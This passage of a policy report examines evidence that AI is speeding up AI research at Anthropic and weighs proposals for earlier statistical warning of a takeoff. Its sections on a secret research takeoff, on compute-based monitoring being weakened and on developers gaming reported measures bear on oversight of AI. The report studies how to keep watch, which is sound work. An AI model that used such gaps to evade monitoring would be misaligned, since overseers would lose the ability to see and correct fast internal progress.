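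Staff surveys have a poor record. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its employees provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and previous research had shown that people are bad at estimating their own gains from AI.

### One company's research speed

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team then spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

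That estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the comparison included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, the easiest kind for AI.

Readers can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but the public has to rely on either METR's judgment of the redacted evidence or a chart of benchmark scores that supports a range of answers.

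A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
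2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to √(labor × computing). With computing fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That brings the estimate to perhaps ten times.

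Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to this estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but such reports have been too unreliable to count as independent proof. The result also depends heavily on the second step. If labor mattered twice as much as computing for experiments, tripling the output would take about five times the labor instead of nine.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's report to estimate AI's own contribution. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI currently makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This figure follows from a doubling if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

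Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All the authors now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors. Their estimate also inherits every weakness of METR's, so 1.7 is best treated as a middle value in a range that starts not far above 1.

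A company's own warning system may not be much faster than outside assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after July 15.

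### Whether economic data can give early warning

The past year supports the view that economic data will come too late. If METR is right, the pace of progress at one of the leading AI companies doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Over much the same period, US output per hour grew at close to its long-run average, so an economist with only the productivity figures would have had no reason to suspect the speedup.

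The research loop also doesn't need customers to continue, at least for a while. Toner and colleagues think AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate in the outside world. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within about a year of November 2026. BLS would not publish productivity figures for 2027 until March 2028.

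Others expect a real takeoff to show quickly in revenue, investment and electricity. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company that wants ten times as many of them will need more chips and more power. The need to pay for these gives the company a strong reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them to itself, and so does competition. Data centers are also hard to hide, and investors study AI companies' sales far more closely than any statistical agency does.

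Some evidence supports this view. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Revenue growth sped up in roughly the same period as research at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding, although Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer direct estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

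But total revenue growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company's share of the total rises. Growth within each company would be better evidence of acceleration.

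Chips and electricity are also weaker signals than they first appear. AI-driven work used only about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in July 2026, so it could have grown eightfold without new chips. Training a leading model may also take less computing than outsiders assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, 机器之心 reported. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for plans to monitor AI through its computing power. A reply points out that "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more, and that experiments need chips as well as the final training run. Still, a takeoff driven by better algorithms could advance far on existing hardware.

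A third group expects bottlenecks to slow a takeoff enough for ordinary statistics to keep up. One bottleneck is within research itself, where *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science, implies that the parts nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole process. If AI did 80% of research instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. People might also keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, so the human share would never disappear.

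Bottlenecks outside the AI companies could matter even more. AI that is excellent at AI research may lack the knowledge to run a hospital or a steel mill. Gaining it may require data that only hospitals and steel mills have, or a long series of real experiments in which each result determines the next test. Firms then have to reorganize, which took decades with electricity. If reorganizing takes even five years, the monthly surveys will be able to track it easily and the annual ones will be of some use.

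This is the strongest position on the economy as most people experience it, and it is supported by surveys that find light use of AI at most firms. It is a weaker reason to rely on economic statistics for warning, because it accepts that they would miss the stage inside AI companies. That stage is harmless only if the systems built there can't do much outside until other firms are ready for them. An AI system that could find weaknesses in computer networks could do harm without any customer reorganizing first.

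### What evidence would divide them

The three positions differ in their predictions for a few measurable quantities. One is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. If that time gets longer, revenue becomes a less useful warning sign. Data on computing use inside the companies would show whether faster research needs more chips or only means using the same chips differently.

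To monitor the bottlenecks, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI needs less data to learn a new task as research becomes more automated, how well training in simulation carries over to real work, and how successfully companies automate the collection of real-world data. Rapid gains on all of these would suggest a short delay between automated research and large effects elsewhere.

Such data might still fail to settle the argument. The workshop's participants mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting a plateau, and each could explain away results that seemed to contradict its view. Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which the plateau camp took as a sign of limited intelligence and the rapid-progress camp considered a software problem that better tools would soon fix. When AI automated more research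 tasks, the rapid-progress camp saw full automation approaching, while the plateau camp saw the easy tasks running out. If nobody has observed a bottleneck, that may be because none exists or because it has not yet begun to matter.

The reaction to METR's report partly supports this. Some people changed their views a great deal, including forecasters who had already expected fast progress and now expect it sooner. Mowshowitz, who already thought the acceleration was obvious, changed his only slightly. Someone who expects a plateau can reply that the tasks METR measured mostly had clear answers, and that messier work will hold research back. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

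## Proposals for faster and fuller measurement

Most proposals for better data on AI concern jobs, and most would add questions to existing US government surveys. These proposals would help economists explain how AI has affected employment. Earlier warning of a takeoff would depend more on records that employers and AI developers already hold, but plans for using those records are less advanced.

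### AI questions in official surveys

On March 5, 2026, nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026) from both parties wrote to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau. They complained that federal data on AI lag well behind private data and suggested changes to three surveys. The monthly household survey, the CPS, would get supplements about AI. The turnover survey, JOLTS, would ask employers for the occupations and wages of people they hire and lose, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs result from AI. The National Longitudinal Survey, which follows young Americans for decades, would ask a new group of them about AI. A Labor Department spokesperson said the department was reviewing the letter, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate coalition calls for data about AI impact on labor market*.

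Two bills would turn requests like these into legal duties. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would require the Census Bureau to ask about AI and its effects on the workforce in its biweekly business survey, BTOS, and to publish the results quarterly for ten years. It would also give JOLTS, the time-use survey and the longitudinal surveys explicit legal authority, which some of them lack. The U.S. House of Representatives' simpler *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would add AI use to the subjects on which a 1913 law requires BLS to collect statistics. That law already requires figures on labor conditions at least once a year and on employment at least once a month, but the bill doesn't specify which survey should supply the AI data.

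| Proposal | Who would collect the data | Timing | Cost | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' letter | BLS and Census Bureau | No date | No figure | Labor Department reviewing it, March 2026 |
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | BLS and Census Bureau | No start date | "Such sums as may be necessary" | Referred to a Senate committee, June 10, 2026 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | BLS | Collection starts within 18 months of enactment | No funding in the bill | House committee approved it, June 25, 2026 |
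| AI questions in the time-use survey | BLS | January 2027, for two years | No figure | Comment period closed September 8, 2026 |
| Online CPS | BLS and Census Bureau | Official figures in the third year | About $60 million a year | Second small field test planned for 2026 |

Only the time-use questions have a firm start date, which FedScoop (2026) reported in July. The committee vote on the AWARE Act was 19 to 14, with one Democrat in favor, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts*. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House* that House members then left Washington in September until after the midterm elections. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse. Even if the AWARE Act became law on January 1, BLS could wait until July 2028 to begin collecting data.

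The quarterly BTOS supplement would be the most useful of these for tracking a takeoff, because it could show whether firms are using AI for more of their work as well as whether more firms are using it. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how quickly the Census Bureau published it. The Bureau took 74 days to publish the last supplement, and at that pace answers from July to September would come out in mid-December. If it published them in four days, as it does for the regular questions, they would come out in early October.

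A quarterly supplement would also increase the burden on businesses. To cover all six panels every 12 weeks, the Bureau would have to send each firm the longer form at every contact, and only about one firm in ten answers even the short form. Rotating the extra questions among the panels would reduce the burden but yield fewer answers to each question.

The AI DATA Act would also have JOLTS group its results by occupation, which some specialists oppose. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that JOLTS asks for company-wide totals and that only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month. Asking them to list occupations and wages would take much more of their time, and some might stop responding. Goldschlag agrees in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* but would still have JOLTS ask whether a business uses AI and perhaps how many hires and departures AI caused. The second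 question would become less useful over time, because the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from other changes.

FAI has drafted three monthly questions for the CPS: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The CPS already records jobs, hours and pay, so researchers could compare users with non-users directly, within about three weeks of the reference week. But the highest frequency option is "daily," so someone who uses AI every day could use 20 times as much without changing their answer. FAI also proposes an annual supplement with a question about time spent using AI, but its top category is four or more hours a day, which would miss most of the work that AI agents do unattended.

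### An online household survey with a parallel test

More questions won't help much if too few people answer them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wants to let households complete the CPS online, which should slow the growth in costs and reach people who won't talk to an interviewer. But people may answer differently on a screen. If more people said yes online when asked whether they had looked for work, the unemployment rate would rise without any change in the job market.

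BLS and the Census Bureau would run the online version alongside the official survey for about 18 months, with 45,000 households a month. Two months of data would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points between the two surveys' unemployment rates. BLS would keep the estimates internal in the first year, publish them as experimental in the second and move the online version into the official survey in the third. If the parallel survey began in early 2027, the move would come in 2029. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) cites a goal of phasing in changes in 2027 and 2028, which looks optimistic without funding for the parallel survey.

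BLS says the online version could be unsafe to use without this test. A similar 18-month survey accompanied the last big redesign, in 1994, and helped users tell real economic changes from the effects of new questions. The Census Bureau did not run the old and new wordings of its AI question side by side when it changed the question in 2025.

After the test, BLS plans to add the parallel sample to the official one. If all of its roughly 40,000 eligible households joined the existing 60,000, sampling error would fall by about 22%. For 5 million young workers in exposed jobs, the smallest change that BLS could confirm between two widely spaced months would fall from 7.5% to about 5.8%, which is still almost 300,000 jobs.

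The main obstacle is money. The $60 million a year equals about 8% of BLS's current budget, though the Census Bureau would do some of the work. In April, Sen. Mark Kelly's office (2026) sent appropriators a group request for $20 million to modernize the CPS and $10 million to enlarge its sample. The president requested about $668 million for BLS in fiscal 2027, down from $708.5 million, according to the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* by COSSA (2026), a social science association. A submission published by COSSA (2026) instead asked Congress for an extra $35.5 million, partly to keep the quality of existing data from declining. New AI questions would compete with that basic work for funding.

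### Occupations in wage records

Employers already report almost every worker's pay to state unemployment insurance agencies each quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Goldschlag and FAI want to add it to these records. The Census Bureau could then publish hires, departures and earnings by occupation in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators. For a group of 5 million young workers, the CPS has about 1,400 respondents, while the wage records would include nearly the whole group. Sampling error would almost disappear, although mistakes in classifying jobs would remain.

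Goldschlag describes two ways to get the occupations:

- **Tax returns.** Taxpayers write their occupation on the federal income tax form, and researchers at the Census Bureau and elsewhere have already turned many of these entries into standard codes. This would add no work for employers.
- **State wage reports.** Employers would add a code for each worker, as Washington State already requires. Other states would have to change their rules and systems, and the federal government can't easily make them use the same standard.

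Tax returns could supply occupation data sooner, but they are weakest for the workers who matter most in tracking AI's effects. People file once a year, so the data would show someone who changed occupations in June under the old one until the next spring. A new graduate's latest return might list "student" or might not exist. State reports would be more current, but employers would have to translate thousands of job titles into codes. FAI thinks language models could help with that. A House committee's draft for fiscal 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for the records.

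Neither route would make the indicators available sooner. The lag is usually given as four to six months after the quarter ends, though Goldschlag puts it at about nine. To shorten it, Goldschlag suggests adding the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month, so records of a July hire should reach the directory by early September.

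The directory's hiring records could be valuable because the employment gap for young workers in ADP's payroll data comes mainly from hiring. Suppose employers normally hire 200,000 young people a month into jobs exposed to AI, and AI reduces that by 50,000. In the first month, employment in a group of 5 million would fall by only 1%, but hiring would fall by 25%. The directory would still need occupation data from another source, and the agencies would need permission to share the records.

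### Linking firms' AI use to their workers

Goldschlag also recommends linking firms' answers about AI in Census surveys to the wage records of their employees. Researchers could then see whether firms that use AI hire fewer people than similar firms that don't, instead of guessing from how exposed occupations are to AI. The Census Bureau already has both sets of data, so employers wouldn't have to answer new questions. The economist Liya Palagashvili also called for this link at a July Senate hearing, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

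The link would be one of the cheapest improvements, and it would help most with attribution. Researchers could follow the same firms before and after they adopt AI, which they can't do with ADP's anonymized clients. The link wouldn't settle attribution, because firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster or planning cuts. A firm that answered no in one two-week period may also have started using AI in the next, which would make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

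Outside researchers would need access to individual records to measure AI's economic effects well. Under the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, the government would look for affordable ways to widen that access while protecting privacy. Because more people would handle confidential data, wider access requires secure facilities and staff to check results before publication.

### Making employers report AI layoffs

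Some lawmakers would go further and require companies to report how AI has affected their workforce. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which two of the senators behind the March letter introduced in November 2025, would require quarterly reports to the Labor Department on job cuts and displacement caused by AI. The PREPARE Act would require companies to say whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report AI's effects on their workforce, and in late August supporters were urging the governor to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

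GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company that loses a big customer, adopts an AI system and cuts 100 jobs could reasonably attribute any number of those cuts to AI, from 0 to 100. It might report 100 to impress investors or 0 to avoid bad publicity. Penalties for false reports wouldn't help much, because no correct number exists. Layoff reports would also miss the beginners whom companies never hired.

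### A token-based intensity index

In their Brookings paper, Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index to measure how much businesses use AI. AI providers already count the tokens their models process. Under the proposal, they would convert these counts into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent, and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set rules for counting tokens and protecting privacy. Businesses that use AI wouldn't have to fill in any forms. The paper gives no cost or start date. Because the counts already exist, a first version could probably come out sooner than data from a new survey.

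Tokens are a poor unit of work unless the index adjusts for efficiency. Suppose an insurer uses AI to process 1,000 claims a month, then changes models:

| | Old model | Efficient model, same work | Efficient model, twice the work | Wordy model, same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims processed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per claim | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Total tokens | 20 million | 5 million | 10 million | 60 million |
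| Token index | 100 | 25 | 50 | 300 |
| Index of claims processed | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

With the efficient model, the token index falls by 75% even though the insurer gets the same work done. If the insurer processes twice as many claims, the index still falls by half. With the wordy model, the index triples with no extra work. Korinek and McKelvey found that tokens per answer were rising about 2.2-fold a year, so a raw count could more than double every year even if the number of answers stayed the same.

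A token-based index of AI use would fall from 100 to 25 if a new model did the same work with a quarter of the tokens. Normalization could correct for this by weighting each model's tokens by the work they do. A token from the new model would then count four times as much as one from the old model, and the index would stay at 100. But the right weight depends on the task. The new model might need a quarter of the tokens for insurance claims and just as many as before for legal memos. Someone would have to test every major model on a range of tasks and update the weights with each release. Publishing raw tokens, spending and computing time alongside the index would let readers see when these measures moved differently.

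Assigning tokens to industries would also be difficult. If a hospital uses AI through a software company, the AI provider may know only the software company. Goldschlag doubts that AI developers have the information to assign industry codes, because official codes apply to individual workplaces and developers may know only the parent company. The index would also miss businesses that run open models on their own computers.

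The index's largest gap in tracking a takeoff inside an AI company is that it measures customers' use of AI. It would include developers' own use only if the rules required them to report it separately. Adding that requirement would be easy, but publishing a total for so few companies could reveal trade secrets.

### Sharing customer records with agencies

AI developers' data lack industry codes, which is a reason to involve statistical agencies. Goldschlag suggests that AI companies tell agencies which businesses buy their services. The Census Bureau could match these businesses to its own records, as it does with companies named on patents, and then compare hiring, wages and productivity by how much AI each firm buys. This would measure the intensity of AI use directly, without relying on an employee's memory.

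The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposes agreements with AI developers and with payroll and hiring companies, including ADP and LinkedIn. The Labor Department's planned AI Workforce Research Hub would link anonymized usage data to figures on jobs and pay. A committee of economists would publish regular forecasts.

A leaked customer list could help a company's competitors, so it matters which agency holds the data. The Census Bureau may use confidential business records only for statistics, and its staff face criminal penalties for disclosing them. A research hub in a department that also enforces labor law would need equally strong limits, or companies might fear that their data would lead to investigations. Companies can also leave a voluntary agreement when the figures become embarrassing. A law requiring them to report would be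 more reliable but harder to pass.

### Pooling data on AI research

Customer records can't show a takeoff that starts before a company releases its new models. To detect one, someone outside the company needs regular data on its research, such as how many hours AI agents work, how much computing they use and how fast algorithms improve. An independent body could collect the same measures from every leading developer and publish only combined figures.

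With so few companies, even a combined figure can reveal a lot about each one. Suppose four developers report 60, 30, 6 and 4 million agent hours for a quarter, and the body publishes the total of 100 million. The second company can subtract its own 30 million and guess that most of the remaining 70 million belongs to the market leader. Publishing only the growth rate would reveal less. But if the smallest company's agent hours tripled, the total would grow by just 8%, and readers might miss the change. To prevent this, the body could also announce whether any company had passed a threshold agreed in advance, without naming the company.

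Companies could still game the measures, for example by counting only agents that employees direct. To catch this, auditors would need to inspect the underlying logs, which would cost more and expose more secrets. METR's study of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks, so repeating it every quarter at four companies would occupy about four such teams nearly all year. Automated counts with occasional audits would be cheaper. Nobody has published a budget for such a body.

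None of the main frontier AI laws in force requires companies to report how much of their research AI does. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, comes closest. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers could describe the risk without reporting the hours worked by AI agents or the computing used, and the state doesn't have to publish the summaries. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the computing used to train general-purpose models, but only for models they put on the market. Adding a few standard numbers to California's summaries would be a modest change, since the reporting channel already exists.

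### An AI satellite account

A *satellite account* gathers data on one activity across many industries without changing headline GDP. Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose one for AI that would identify investment in chips, data centers and models, and the AI services each industry buys. BEA would compile it using better price indexes, which could use benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Ideally, the account would also subtract hidden costs, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks and damage to the value of copyrighted work.

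An account like this could settle some disputes about AI's contribution to growth, including how much software investment to count. Part of the data may come from the 2025 edition of the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which, according to Goldschlag, was set to ask companies what they spend on AI. At the survey's current pace, those answers would come out in late 2027.

Estimates of hidden costs would be much more speculative than measured spending, and combining the two could make the account less credible. BEA could publish them separately. The paper doesn't estimate what the account would cost. BEA last updated its digital economy account in 2023, which suggests that an AI account could also be hard to maintain. If an AI account had the same lag as the digital economy account, about a year, data for 2027 would appear in late 2028.

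### Which proposals would give earlier warning

The table applies the proposals to the earlier example of a takeoff that begins inside an AI company on January 1, 2027, and reaches customers on July 1. With existing data, the first clear signal would come from the business survey on August 26. The dates assume that each proposal was already running when the takeoff began.

| Proposal | Possible date of a clear signal | Main gain |
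|---|---|---|
| Pooled research data, published 30 days after each quarter | April 30, 2027 | Covers the months before release |
| Monthly token index, published after 30 days | Late September 2027 | Shows heavier use by existing customers |
| New-hire records with occupations | October 2027 | Shows a fall in hiring |
| Quarterly BTOS supplement | October or December 2027 | Shows which work AI is doing |
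| Wage records with occupations | January to June 2028 | Follows detailed occupations |
| Larger CPS sample | February 2028, instead of April | Confirms smaller changes in employment |
| AI satellite account | Late 2028 | Explains AI's part in GDP |

In this example, only the pooled research data would give a warning earlier than the existing business survey, by almost four months and before the new model went on sale. The token index and new-hire records could still give the first warning if the takeoff came from heavier use by existing customers, which the survey's yes-or-no question would miss. The other proposals would mostly help economists work out afterward what had happened and who had lost or gained.

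That later explanation is still worth funding, especially if change is slow. Linking the Census Bureau's existing records would cost little and burden nobody, so it makes sense to start there while Congress considers larger projects. A few comparable numbers from each AI company would be more useful for early warning than a long new questionnaire for thousands of businesses.

These data will be useful only if people trust the agencies that publish them. Explicitly authorizing surveys in law would make them harder for an administration to cancel, but Congress could then also dictate questions that the agencies consider poor, such as questions about occupations in JOLTS. The submission published by COSSA also asks for a modernization fund under the BLS commissioner's control. The fund would give the agency more say over how it improves its surveys, but the president could still dismiss the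 commissioner, as happened in August 2025.
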